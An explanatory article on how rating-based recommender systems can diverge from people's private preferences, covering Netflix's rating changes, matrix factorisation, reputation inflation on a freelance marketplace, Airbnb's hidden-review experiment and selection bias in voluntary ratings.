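# Recommender-system ratings as a proxy for private preferences

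## What does a rating-based recommender predict?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as films, songs, products or news stories, for a particular person from a catalogue too large to browse. Many of these systems run on ratings. People score the things they have tried, the software estimates what score each person would give the things they have not tried, and the platform shows the highest estimates first. This serves people well as long as a rating tracks how good the item is for the person who gave it, which it often roughly does. Netflix relied on star ratings for years before dropping them in 2017, and its managers talked fairly openly about what they thought was wrong with the ratings.

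### Netflix drops its stars

Until April 2017, Netflix members could rate a title from one to five stars. Netflix also showed stars beside titles a member had not yet watched, to indicate how much it expected that member to enjoy them. Many members mistook these predictions for an average of everyone's opinion, according to MacRumors (2017) and to Cameron Johnson, Netflix's director of product innovation, in the official announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. People had learned what stars mean from shops and review sites, where a restaurant's stars average all its reviews and a reviewer may be writing mainly for other people. Members who carried that idea over to Netflix were rating for an audience that mostly did not exist. Johnson did not say whether this changed the number of stars they gave.

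In the new system, members gave a thumbs-up to request more titles of the same kind and a thumbs-down to remove a title from their homepage. A "% Match" score replaced the predicted stars and, like them, was a forecast for one person. Netflix kept the old star ratings and continued to use them for suggestions.

Another complaint, besides confusion, was that star ratings matched poorly with what members watched. Todd Yellin, the vice president of product, had told journalists in March that Netflix at one point held over 10 billion star ratings, and that more than half of all members had rated more than 50 titles. But according to Variety, members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, then watch the silly films more often. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* has the fuller quotation, in which Yellin imagines someone who gives five stars to a documentary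 about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, but watches the Sandler film ten times as often. He concluded, "What you do versus what you say you like are different things." Yellin's example was a rhetorical question, so the "ten times" is not a measurement.

Neil Hunt, another Netflix executive, gave a third explanation, according to Business Insider's *Netflix will kill its 5-star rating system in favor of 'thumbs-up, thumbs-down'*. He said that people using a five-star scale rate like critics, scoring a film's quality instead of their own enjoyment. If someone enjoys a bad film but gives it two stars, the system treats the rating as a sign that they hated it.

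These complaints need different remedies. A clearer label might correct members' belief that their stars went into a public average, and a better question might get them to rate their enjoyment. Neither would help if people report their enjoyment accurately and still choose to watch something else.

Netflix had tested thumbs on hundreds of thousands of members in 2016, and both the announcement and Variety reported 200% more rating activity, or three times as much. What's on Netflix's *Why Netflix Removed Its 5-Star Ratings* relays a lower figure, twice as many ratings, and a different reason for the rise. Johnson thought people rated more because they understood that thumbs teach the system their tastes, while the article attributes the rise to effort, since choosing between three, four and five stars takes more thought than giving a thumb. The test changed both the meaning of a rating and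 the effort it took, so it can't separate their effects. Three times as many ratings is more data, but it isn't evidence that each thumb is closer to what the person privately thinks.

In 2018 Netflix announced the end of its written user reviews, which other members could read. Fortune (2018) noted that the vast majority of users never used them. In April 2022 Netflix added a "double thumbs up", the first change to the rating system since 2017, according to The Next Web's *Netflix's new 'double thumbs up' rating isn't enough for nerds like us* (2022). The company's stated reason, in Adgully's *Netflix introduces 'two-thumps' rating option*, was that feelings "can go beyond a simple like or dislike". The change restored some of the gradation lost when Netflix dropped star ratings.

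### Private utility, posted rating, predicted rating

Three quantities are easy to run together here, and they need separate names.

Private utility, written v, is how good an item is for a particular person by their own standards. This can mean at least three things: how much they enjoy the item at the time, whether they would choose it over the alternatives, or whether they are glad afterwards to have spent time on it. One person could enjoy the Sandler film more and choose it more often, but be gladder a month later to have seen the documentary.

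The posted rating, r, is the score a person enters on the platform, whether or not anyone else can see it. A public rating is a posted rating that other people can see, alone or as part of an average. The predicted rating, r̂, is the recommender's estimate of the score a person would post for an item they have not rated. Netflix used to show r̂ as stars beside titles a member had not watched, and many members mistook it for an average of public ratings.

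Textbook treatments usually assume a link between a person's preference, v, and their rating, r. Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan (2011), in *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, a standard survey, suppose that each person has an underlying preference for every item and that a rating approximately equals that preference, possibly with noise added. Pennock, Horvitz and colleagues (2000), in *Collaborative Filtering by Personality Diagnosis*, model the noise explicitly. In their model, each user has a vector of "true" ratings that the system's designer can't observe, and each reported rating is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the true one. That one random term covers mood, the other titles the user rated in the same session and any other outside influence.

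Centred errors fall above and below the truth equally often and average out as ratings accumulate, so under this model a platform with enough data could recover v to any accuracy. But Yellin and Hunt described people rating documentaries too high and trashy films they enjoyed too low. More ratings with these biases would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

### Filling in the matrix

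Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, recall that Netflix once equated recommending a video with predicting how many stars a person would give it after watching. It did so partly because, when it sent out DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched the disc.

The raw material is a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Ekstrand and colleagues give a toy version, with question marks where someone has not rated a film:

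| | Batman Begins | Alice in Wonderland | Dumb and Dumber | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 4 | ? | 3 | 5 |
| User B | ? | 5 | 4 | ? |
| User C | 5 | 4 | 2 | ? |

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's ratings from the ratings of people with similar rating histories. For example, A is the only person who has rated *Equilibrium*, and gave it five stars. A and C both rated *Batman Begins* above *Dumb and Dumber*, which is some sign of similar taste, so it looks reasonable to predict a high rating from C. This method needs no description of the films. The alternative, content filtering, uses the attributes of items, such as the hundreds of musical characteristics that trained analysts score for each song at the internet radio service Pandora.

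Real tables are large and mostly blank. The data that Netflix released for a public contest, the Netflix Prize, contained more than 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by about 480,000 customers (Koren, 2010, *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*). The average customer had rated 208 films, so about 99% of the cells were empty.

The most successful methods in the contest were forms of matrix factorisation, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out for a general technical audience. The method gives every person and every item a short list of numbers, perhaps 20 to 100 of them, and predicts the rating of item i by person u as

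r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The user bias bᵤ is how far this person's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and the item bias bᵢ is the same measure for the item's ratings. The vector qᵢ describes the item along a set of hidden dimensions, and pᵤ describes how much the person likes items that are high on each. The dot product pᵤ · qᵢ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The dimensions come from fitting the model, not from anyone choosing them. Some look like "serious versus escapist", while others have no clear interpretation.

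To fit the numbers, the algorithm looks for values that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ)² + λ(‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖² + bᵤ² + bᵢ²), summed over the pairs (u, i) with a known rating

The first part is squared error. The second is a penalty on large parameter values, weighted by λ, that keeps the model from fitting the few known ratings too closely. One common procedure goes through the known ratings one at a time, compares each with the current prediction, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

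Take a made-up member and a made-up documentary. The overall mean is 3.5. The member is a slightly harsh rater (bᵤ = −0.2) and the documentary is better liked than most titles (bᵢ = 0.4). Suppose there are only two dimensions, which happen to look like seriousness and slowness. The member has pᵤ = (0.8, −0.5), so they mark serious films up and slow ones down. The documentary has qᵢ = (1.0, 0.4). Then

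r̂ = 3.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 + (0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 4.3

For a comedy with an item bias of 0.1 and the vector (−0.6, 0.2), the same sum gives 3.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 + (−0.48 − 0.10) = 2.82. A platform that recommends the item with the highest prediction shows the documentary first. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that real systems may also use other criteria to build the final list, though most of the methods they cover start by ranking items by predicted preference.

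### What the fitted number estimates

Squared error has a known consequence. Suppose a forecaster has to name a single number c for an uncertain rating r and pays a cost of (r − c)². The expected cost works out as

E[(r − c)²] = Var(r) + (E[r] − c)²

The forecaster can do nothing about the variance, and the second term vanishes when c is the mean of r. So a model fitted by squared error heads for the mean posted rating, given whatever it can tell about the person and the item. And because the sum covers only the pairs with a known rating, it's the mean among items that get rated:

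r̂ᵤᵢ ≈ E[rᵤᵢ | u rates i]

The approximation is loose for people and items with few ratings, where the penalty term pulls the estimate towards the average. But v appears nowhere in the objective. If v goes on the same star scale as r, for the sake of subtraction, the distance between them splits into three pieces:

r̂ − v = (r̂ − E[r | rated]) + (E[r | rated] − E[r]) + (E[r] − v)

The first bracket is ordinary prediction error, which more data or a better model can reduce. The second accounts for how the scores people choose to post may differ from those they would give if they had to rate everything. The third is any difference between a person's private opinion and the score they enter.

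Netflix judged entries to the Netflix Prize on prediction error alone. It offered a million dollars to whoever could beat its own algorithm, Cinematch, by 10% at predicting ratings that it had held back. It measured error as root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and posted ratings. Cinematch scored 0.9514, and after almost three years the winning team reached 0.8554, a real achievement in predicting r. But the held-back scores were also posted ratings, entered by the same members under the same conditions, so a model could have won with predictions far from v, and the test would not have shown it.

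The gap between r̂ and v has five possible sources:

- A person may shade a score because of who will read it or be affected by it, which is the audience effect.
- People decide for themselves what to try and what to rate, and as Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, observe, the items they rate are not a random selection.
- The same opinion can come out as a different number depending on the scale, the moment, and what else is on the screen.
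- A prediction for one person borrows from the ratings of other people, whose tastes may differ from theirs in ways the matrix does not reveal.
- "Want" is ambiguous between enjoying, choosing and later endorsing, so a rating can be a faithful answer to one question and a poor answer to another.

Some distortions are harmless. If a member rates everything half a star too low, the half star goes into bᵤ, which lowers all of that member's predictions equally and doesn't change their order. More generally, a distortion that preserves a person's ranking of items doesn't change the top recommendation, at least if the model predicts that person's scores well. Distortions that favour some items over others can change which item is recommended first.

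Personalisation adjusts to each individual's rating behaviour, so it doesn't remove differences between ratings and private preferences. If nearly everybody adds half a star to films on worthy subjects, the half star ends up in the item biases of those films and raises everyone's predictions for them. If only some members do it, the fit puts it into their personal vectors. Two people who both mark up serious films will have similar rating histories, and the algorithm will use each person's ratings to predict the other's, because a shared scoring habit produces the same pattern in the rating matrix as a shared taste.

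Koren notes that the average Netflix rating jumped from around 3.4 to above 3.6 stars in early 2004, that people score items relative to others they rated around the same time, and that a member's three stars may mean "neutral" one year and "dissatisfied" another. He refines the model by letting the biases and the personal vectors vary over time, which improves the predictions considerably. A time-varying bias can closely follow a jump in scores whether people started liking their films more or just started giving more stars.

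The invented member's weight of 0.8 on seriousness might combine −0.4 from enjoyment with 1.2 from a feeling that serious films deserve high marks. With the other numbers unchanged, enjoyment alone gives the documentary 3.1 and the comedy 3.54, so the comedy should be first. (If v means what the member will later be glad to have watched, the documentary may still be the right choice.) The recommender puts the documentary first at 4.3, and the member watches it, is rather bored, and gives it four stars.

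## Are people franker when a rating stays private?

In principle, the audience effect is easy to test by comparing how people rate the same thing in public and in private. An online marketplace for freelance work came close to this when it collected two scores for each finished job and told employers it would keep one private. Many employers gave much harsher private scores than public ones. Airbnb ran a narrower test by hiding each review until the other side had written theirs, and average scores barely changed. In both cases people were rating other people, whereas most recommender systems deal with films, songs and products.

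### Reasons to shade a score

In the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran called it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they really want because of perceived social pressure. Kuran wrote mostly about politics, such as citizens who applaud a government they despise. In Kuran's account, people deciding what to say in public weigh the effect of saying it, how others will treat them afterwards, and the satisfaction of speaking their mind. Since each person sees only what others say in public, a whole population can be wrong about what most of its members think.

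Raters have motives to shade even a low-stakes star rating. The most obvious is fear of retaliation. Where both sides rate each other, a bad score can bring a bad score back, and even where the rules prevent that, the other person can complain, bad-mouth the rater or refuse to work with them again. Other raters don't want to do harm, because they know that one poor score can mean much less work for a freelancer with few past jobs. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), a study of a freelance marketplace, reports that some raters gave each of these reasons. In a survey of the platform's employers, 20% said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

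People also use ratings to return a favour. Johnen and Ng (2023), in *Ratings & Reciprocity*, model a buyer who leaves a good rating when

(κq − p)Δ ≥ e

Here q is the product's quality, p is its price, κ is the share of the product's value that the buyer thinks the seller may fairly take, Δ is the pleasure of returning a kindness, and e is the effort of rating. If κ = 0.8, a product worth 10 that sells for 9 gives κq − p = 8 − 9 = −1, so it gets no rating. A product worth 6 that sells for 3 gives 4.8 − 3 = 1.8, so it gets a good rating if e is small enough. The worse product gets the better reputation because it was the better deal. Sellers can exploit this by cutting prices early to collect good ratings, then raising prices later. Johnen and Ng also cite an experiment by Cabral and Li in which paying buyers a dollar for any rating, good or bad, led to 22% fewer negative ratings.

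Some raters want to look discerning, which can lower a score as easily as raise it. Filippas and colleagues suggest that reviewers on Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, like to be known for good, honest reviews. On a film site, the same wish might lead someone to mark down a comedy they enjoyed. Neil Hunt described this behaviour when he complained that Netflix members rated like critics, although they had almost no audience to impress.

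### Two scores for the same job

Employers on the freelance marketplace hire people for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer scores the worker from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. The platform combines these into one score, with skills and quality of work counting for 20% each, and availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation counting for 15% each. The worker rates the employer too, but neither side sees the other's score until both have rated or 14 days have passed, so a worker can't give the employer a bad score in retaliation.

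Scores still rose steeply. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020), a later version of the study, gives an average of 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 and 4.85 in May 2016. About half a star of that rise came in 2007. The share of contracts with a perfect score went from 33% (32% in the 2017 version) to 85%. The paper describes this as a change over six years, though its charts cover 2007 to 2016.

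Average scores may have risen because the work improved or because employers lowered their standards. Filippas and colleagues call the second possibility reputation inflation, meaning that average scores rise without a matching rise in raters' satisfaction. To tell the two apart, they needed a second measure of employers' satisfaction, which the platform happened to create. In April 2013 it began asking employers, alongside the public rating, whether they would hire the same freelancer again for a similar project. It told them that neither the worker nor future employers would see the answer.

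| Private answer: hire again? | Share of employers | Gave 4 stars or more in public | Gave more than 4.75 in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28.4% | 15.7% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69.3% | 34.3% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96.4% | 71.3% |
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | about 100% | 95.7% |

About 15% of employers gave one of the two negative answers in private, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public over the same period. The mismatch ran in one direction, since employers who were pleased in private almost never gave a bad public score. Many unhappy employers left no public score, so the table understates how much dissatisfaction stayed private.

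Some of this gap could come from honest answers, because the two questions differ. Suppose a freelancer is punctual, friendly and always available, but not very good at the work. An employer could truthfully give five on the four dimensions that count for 15% each, three for skills and two for quality. The weighted score would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.0, yet the employer might never hire that person again. So we can't attribute all of the 28.4% to shading. Honest answers are less likely to explain the 15.7% who would definitely not rehire the worker but still gave a nearly perfect score.

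Comparing trends avoids this problem, since a fixed difference between two questions doesn't produce a growing gap. In June 2014 the platform changed its private question, asking employers to score from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the freelancer to a friend or colleague. From then until February 2015, the average private score fell while the average public score rose slightly. Relative to their starting levels, the two moved 3.5 percentage points apart. The same employers gave both scores for the same contracts, so better work is unlikely to explain the rise in public scores.

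### Estimating satisfaction from the written reviews

The private scores cover only a short period, and most of the rise came years earlier. To study the full history, Filippas and colleagues used the comments that employers wrote next to their star ratings. They took reviews from the earliest quarter in their data and counted the words and short phrases in each, giving less weight to those that appear in nearly every review. Then they fitted a model that predicts the star rating from these weighted counts. For a review from 2015, the model estimates how many stars an employer who wrote those words would have given under the standards of the early period.

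The average public score rose 0.90 stars over this series, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the average score predicted from the review text reached only 4.25. Filippas, Horton and Golden attribute the remaining 0.61 stars (67.7% of the rise, calculated before rounding) to lower standards. In *Reputation Inflation* (2019), they repeated the exercise with a larger set of later reviews as training data, and the share was 56.6%.

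They also tried a simpler check that needs no predictive model. They collected sentences that appeared word for word in reviews from both 2008 and 2015 and compared the reviews' star ratings. Across 7,300 pairs, the same sentence came with 0.11 more stars in 2015, about half of the 0.21-star rise in the overall average between those years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

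Both checks assume that the words kept their meaning. If praise inflates too, so that work once called good is now called great, the text method underestimates how far standards fell. There are signs of this in the data, where one employer called a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". Filippas and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds.

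But the method could also overstate inflation. A model that predicts scores imperfectly tends to make predictions too close to the average of the period it was trained on. If employers did become happier, the predicted scores would rise by less than their happiness did, and the method would count some real improvement as inflation. Filippas and colleagues got similar results with other training periods and algorithms, and their tests found no selection bias. These checks are reassuring, but any imperfect predictor has this tendency, so "lower bound" is too strong. The private scores are better evidence that inflation happened at all, because they don't depend on a text model.

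The percentage has also changed considerably between versions. In 2017, Filippas and colleagues attributed 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. In later versions they attribute more than half, but they also leave out contracts worth less than ten dollars, which may explain part of the change. In the abstract of the published article, *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) say only that "much of the observed increase" is inflation.

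The published article covers five marketplaces. The 2020 version describes the other four: a competing site for freelance work, a home-sharing platform, a market for short-term rentals of a durable good, and a service that sends customers a nearby provider. Average scores rose in all four, which shows that rising scores are common. However, only the first marketplace supplied records detailed enough to separate lower standards from happier customers, so the data from the other four don't show how much of the rise is inflation.

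### How "bad" moves with the average

Reluctance to give bad scores can explain why ratings are high, but it can explain why they keep climbing only if a given score becomes more painful to give over time. Filippas and colleagues argue that it does, because employers judge a worker's score against other workers' scores. A worker with four stars looked better than most when the average was 3.74, but the same score is a warning sign when the average is 4.85. An employer who wants to spare a mediocre worker then has to give five stars, which slightly raises the average for the next employer.

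They back this up with a small formal model, in which employers can post only two scores, good or bad.

1. A share θ of workers are high quality and do a job well with probability q_H. The rest do it well with the lower probability q_L.
2. An employer sees whether the job went well and posts a score. The next employer sees only that score, works out how likely the worker is to be high quality, and pays the expected value of the work. Let Δw be the difference in pay between a worker with a good score and one with a bad score.
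3. If the job went badly, the employer gets a benefit b from saying so. But employer i also feels a fraction cᵢ of the harm to the worker, through guilt or through trouble the worker might cause. The employer posts a false good score when b ≤ cᵢΔw.
4. Let p be the share of disappointed employers who tell the truth. Nobody in the model posts a false bad score, so a bad score always means a bad job. A good score may mean a good job or a merciful employer. Bayes' rule then gives

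Δw(p) = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²)

where k is the share of all jobs that go badly.

5. The market settles where the share of employers willing to tell the truth, given Δw(p), equals p itself.

Filippas and colleagues illustrate the model with θ = 0.5, q_H = 0.8 and q_L = 0.2, so half of all jobs go badly. If every employer is honest, a worker with a good score earns 0.68 and one with a bad score earns 0.32, so Δw is 0.36. If we add two made-up assumptions, that b is 0.12 and that cᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, only employers with cᵢ below 0.12/0.36, or one in three, want to keep reporting bad jobs truthfully. As the others start posting false good scores, a good score becomes weaker evidence of quality and workers who have one earn less. The process stops when p reaches 0.5 and Δw has fallen to 0.24. By then 75% of scores are good instead of 50%, though the work is unchanged,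 and the chance that a worker with a good score is high quality has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6.

The model also explains why employers are franker in private. If no future employer sees a score, it can't affect the worker's pay, so Δw is zero and even a tiny benefit from honesty is enough to make the employer rate honestly.

The equation and the verbal argument differ, though, on how penalties change as shading spreads. In the equation, the penalty for a bad score shrinks, from 0.36 to 0.24 in the example, which slows inflation. In the verbal argument, the penalty for any given score grows, because four stars hurts more once everybody else has five. This is because the basic model has only two scores, so "bad" never changes its meaning. On real scales, scores in between can go from acceptable to damning. The basic model leaves out this shift, which would keep ratings climbing.

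Ratings inflation also differs from price inflation because rating scales have a maximum. In 2017 Filippas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores within each quarter could be explained by which worker was being rated. The unexplained share rose from 0.32 in 2007 to 0.70 in 2016. Treating that increase as noise is right only if the spread of workers' abilities stayed about the same. For software that learns from ratings, losing information about differences between workers is worse than a general upward drift. A time-varying bias of the sort Koren used can correct for everyone adding half a star, but it can't recover the difference between two workers who both have five stars.

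### The private scores go public

In March 2015 the marketplace announced that it would average the scores it had kept private and display the result on each worker's profile. It updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so that workers couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Because employers answered the same question and only the audience changed, comparing scores from before and after the announcement is a cleaner test than comparing answers to two differently worded questions.

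Private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. In the 2019 version, Filippas and colleagues compare each private score with the score their text model predicts for the same contract. In a sample of about 900,000 contracts, the gap widened by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale after publication. Their preferred estimate, from a smaller sample, is an immediate jump of about 0.07 points and a further rise of 0.011 points a month. They calculate that the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years at that pace, but they expect the rise to slow as it nears the top.

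The gap of 0.13 points is small, about 8% of a standard deviation. Private scores were already high, averaging around nine out of ten, and they weren't completely private because the platform could see them. The episode is fairly good evidence that employers respond to a change of audience, although the platform made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group of employers whose scores stayed private.

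Filippas and colleagues think that guilt explains the response better than fear. Workers couldn't identify who had marked them down, so fear of retaliation gave employers no new reason to be generous, whereas reluctance to damage someone's livelihood did. They concede in the 2020 version that workers may also have started asking employers for good private scores once those scores counted. If guilt is the main motive, this isn't quite preference falsification in Kuran's sense, because an employer who can't be identified is under little social pressure to be kind. The motive makes no difference to a system that learns from the scores, since r is above v either way.

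### Airbnb hides reviews until both sides have written

Airbnb's experiment isolates retaliation more directly. Before 2014 the company posted each review as soon as someone submitted it, so whoever wrote second could reward or punish whoever wrote first, as Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* explains. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) compares that system with one in which neither side could read the other's review until both had written or two weeks had passed since checkout. The reviews still became public, so the new rule removed only the chance to react to what the other person had written.

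The experiment began in May 2014 and covered trips that ended up to mid-June. In an appendix to the study, Fradkin and colleagues give these results for guests' reviews of hosts:

| | Reviews posted at once | Reviews hidden until both had written |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating of five stars | 74% | 73% |
| Five stars in every category | 48% | 47% |
| Negative review text | 13% | 14% |

Hosts' reviews of guests changed by similarly small amounts. These differences are statistically solid, but too small to show that the new rule brought out a lot of suppressed criticism. Fradkin and colleagues conclude that the rule reduced retaliation and the returning of favours, and lowered ratings as a result. It didn't reduce adverse selection, in which poor listings survive because guests can't tell them from good ones.

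Hiding reviews may also have removed some scores that were too low. Charts in the same appendix by Fradkin and colleagues show that one-star ratings became less common, while three- and four-star ratings became more common. One-star ratings are rare, so the drop hardly affects the average, but it is consistent with some guests having retaliated after reading a nasty review from their host. If so, an audience can push some ratings up and others down, and the two effects partly cancel out in the average.

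People also reviewed sooner under the new rule. Once one side had submitted a review, guests were 39% more likely than before to respond within a day, and hosts were 74% more likely. Fradkin and colleagues attribute the overall increase in reviewing to reviewers' curiosity about the hidden review or their wish to make their own visible. Some of the fall in ratings could have come from the extra reviewers rather than from greater candour, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate them from people who would have reviewed anyway.

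The Airbnb result fits with what happened on the freelance marketplace, where scores inflated even though the site had from the start hidden reviews until both sides had written theirs. Neither result would make much sense if fear of a retaliatory review were the main reason for generous scores. Guests who have stayed in someone's home have other reasons to be nice about it, and the experiment didn't change those.

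### Films, books and products

Filippas and colleagues expect much less of this with products. A film loses little from one bad rating, and its makers are unlikely to find out who gave it, so cᵢ is close to zero and most people should be honest. In 2017 they wrote that the model predicts no inflation for products, but by 2020 they had softened this to "less acute". They point to product and business rating sites, where averages are lower, scores are more spread out and in some cases ratings fall over time. This evidence is weaker than what they have for freelancers, because ratings can fall for reasons unrelated to candour, for instance because a product's first buyers are its keenest.

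When the rated party is a business such as a hotel, researchers disagree about whether replying to reviews discourages or encourages complaints. A study by Davide Proserpio and Georgios Zervas, cited by Filippas and colleagues, found that hotels received fewer but longer negative reviews after they started replying. Perhaps a reply reminds people that someone will read their criticism and mind it. But Judith Chevalier and colleagues argue that replies encourage complaints because reviewers think the hotel is listening.

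A more basic limitation for films is that the model assumes people shade a score only to avoid harming the person rated, or because of what that person might do in return. It leaves out people who give a documentary five stars to look serious, or hide how much they liked a silly comedy. Such shading may matter more for a recommender than employers' kindness does, because it can put two films in the wrong order, while kindness mostly raises bad scores towards good ones, so that items bunch together near the top.

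Neither the freelance marketplace nor Airbnb offers any evidence on how common that is, since nobody there rated a film. Netflix's stars were close to private, and its executives still complained about them, which suggests that hiding ratings isn't enough to make them match v, at least when v means enjoyment or choice. But raters respond to the audience they expect, so members who mistook the predicted stars for a public average may have shaded their own ratings anyway.

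## Whose opinions are missing when rating is voluntary?

Even honest ratings can skew a recommender's predictions, because people choose what to rate. Unhappy employers on the freelance marketplace often posted no public score, and many listeners don't bother to rate songs they feel indifferent about. In 2006, an internet radio service run by Yahoo asked thousands of listeners to rate songs picked at random. They gave these songs far fewer high scores than they had given to songs they chose themselves. A platform can correct for this if it knows how likely each rating was to appear, but it usually has to guess that probability.

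### When a blank carries information

Imagine a complete version of the rating matrix, with the score each person would give each item if they had to rate everything. The platform sees only some of the cells, and what matters is why it sees those and not others. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, borrow three definitions from the statisticians Roderick Little and Donald Rubin:

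- Scores are missing completely at random if the chance of seeing a score has nothing to do with any of the scores.
- Scores are missing at random if that chance depends only on scores the platform can see. For example, people who gave five stars to the first film in a series may be more likely to rate the second, but the platform has those five stars on record.
- Scores are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing scores themselves, as when people skip songs they feel lukewarm about.

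Write R for the complete scores, R_obs for the visible ones and o for the pattern of filled and empty cells. If scores are missing at random, the probability of everything the platform sees splits in two:

P(o, R_obs) = P(o | R_obs) × P(R_obs)

If scores are missing at random, the likelihood splits into two factors, one for which scores are visible and one for the scores themselves. Only the second involves people's tastes, so a model can fit the visible scores and ignore how they came to be visible. Matrix factorisation does this when it adds up errors over the known ratings alone. If scores are missing not at random, the likelihood doesn't split this way, and a model that ignores which scores are missing gives biased estimates.

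The usual accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem because the test ratings, as in the Netflix Prize, are also ones people chose to post. In *Recommender Systems*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people post only five-star ratings. A model trained on these ratings predicts five stars for everything, and its measured error is zero because the test ratings are all fives too, even though every unrated item might deserve one star. Real ratings can also be heavily skewed, and about 90% of YouTube's ratings at the time were the maximum.

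Testing predictions against voluntary ratings can also make the worse predictions look better. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) took 100,000 film ratings, used a model to fill in the missing ones, and treated the completed matrix as the truth. They then revealed about 5% of it, mostly high ratings, and compared two sets of predictions. The first was perfect except that it predicted five stars for some one-star ratings. The second made the same number of mistakes, but with four-star ratings. Across the full matrix, the first set's average error was four times as large, at 0.102 stars against 0.026. On the revealed ratings, its error was only 0.011 against 0.173, because hardly any one-star ratings had been revealed.

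### Ten random songs

Yahoo's LaunchCast service played each listener a personal radio station, which they could adjust by rating songs on a five-point scale. Between 22 August and 12 September 2006, 35,786 listeners in the United States followed a link in the player to a study website, filled in a questionnaire and rated ten songs. Marlin and colleagues, who first published the results in 2007, drew the songs at random from a pool of 1,000 and supplied a 30-second clip of each. Their main sample was the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs from the pool in ordinary use, which let the researchers compare ratings of random songs with ratings of songs the listeners had chosen to rate.

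Scores of four and five were many times rarer among the randomly chosen songs. When the researchers ranked the songs by how much their two sets of scores differed, even the median song had two very different distributions, so a few unusual songs didn't cause the gap.

Listeners were partly aware of their own selectiveness. In the questionnaire, 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. They also estimated how often they rate the songs they hear:

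| Opinion of the song | Rate it very often | Rate it often | Less often or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 93.9% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Like | 72.6% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 26.8% | 36.7% |
| Don't like | 64.2% | 22.5% | 13.3% |
| Hate | 77.6% | 12.5% | 10.0% |

In *Recommender Systems*, Marlin and colleagues call the dip in the middle an apathy effect and attribute it to how LaunchCast worked. Rating was a listener's only control over the music, so people had good reason to rate songs they wanted to hear again or never again, and little reason to rate songs they didn't mind. A site that uses ratings differently would give people different reasons to rate, so the pattern of missing ratings would also be different.

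Marlin and colleagues set aside 400 participants and estimated the chance that a song had a posted rating for each score the listener would give it. They calculated this by dividing how often each score turned up in ordinary use by how often it turned up for random songs. The chances for scores of one to five were 1.4%, 1.1%, 2.7%, 6.3% and 22.5%. A five-star song was therefore 16 times as likely to have a rating as a one-star song, although most people said in the questionnaire that they rated hated songs very often.

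Both results may be right. The questionnaire was about songs people had heard, while the estimates cover all the songs in the pool, and a station tuned to someone's taste seldom plays songs they hate. If this explains the difference, most of the missing low scores are for songs the listener never heard on the station, so getting people to rate more of what they hear would recover few of them.

People do not seem to have been much stricter in the study than in ordinary use. Each participant rated ten songs, and in about 1,700 cases the participant had already rated the song on LaunchCast. The two scores generally agreed well, which suggests that the distortion lay mainly in which songs people rated, not in how they scored them. However, some people may have remembered their earlier score, and the comparison covers only songs that participants had previously chosen to rate.

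Marlin and colleagues also caution that the gap between the two sets of scores doesn't prove that ratings are missing not at random. A jazz fan might rate only jazz songs, and rate them highly. If the fan's visible ratings reveal this taste, a good enough model could predict both which songs they rate and what they would think of the rest, and the missing scores would have no further influence on which songs get rated. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with nearly two-thirds of listeners saying that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it.

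A model that ignored missing ratings was off by 1.21 stars on average for random songs, while one that accounted for them using the estimated chances above was off by only 0.71. Making the first model more complex slightly increased its error on random songs, because it fitted the self-chosen ratings more closely. When the second model had to learn the chances, even with strong hints, its error was lower than the first model's but still far above 0.71. It tended to predict a two for almost every missing score.

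### Keen buyers and strong feelings

Product reviews also pass through two filters, since someone has to buy the product and then take the trouble to review it. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected more than four million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. Between 72% and 78% of ratings in each category were four or five stars. A chart of the ratings looks roughly like a letter J, with some at one star, fewer in the middle and a tall column at five. Even products that averaged three stars showed this kind of split, so a middling average usually reflected disagreement among buyers rather than a shared lukewarm opinion.

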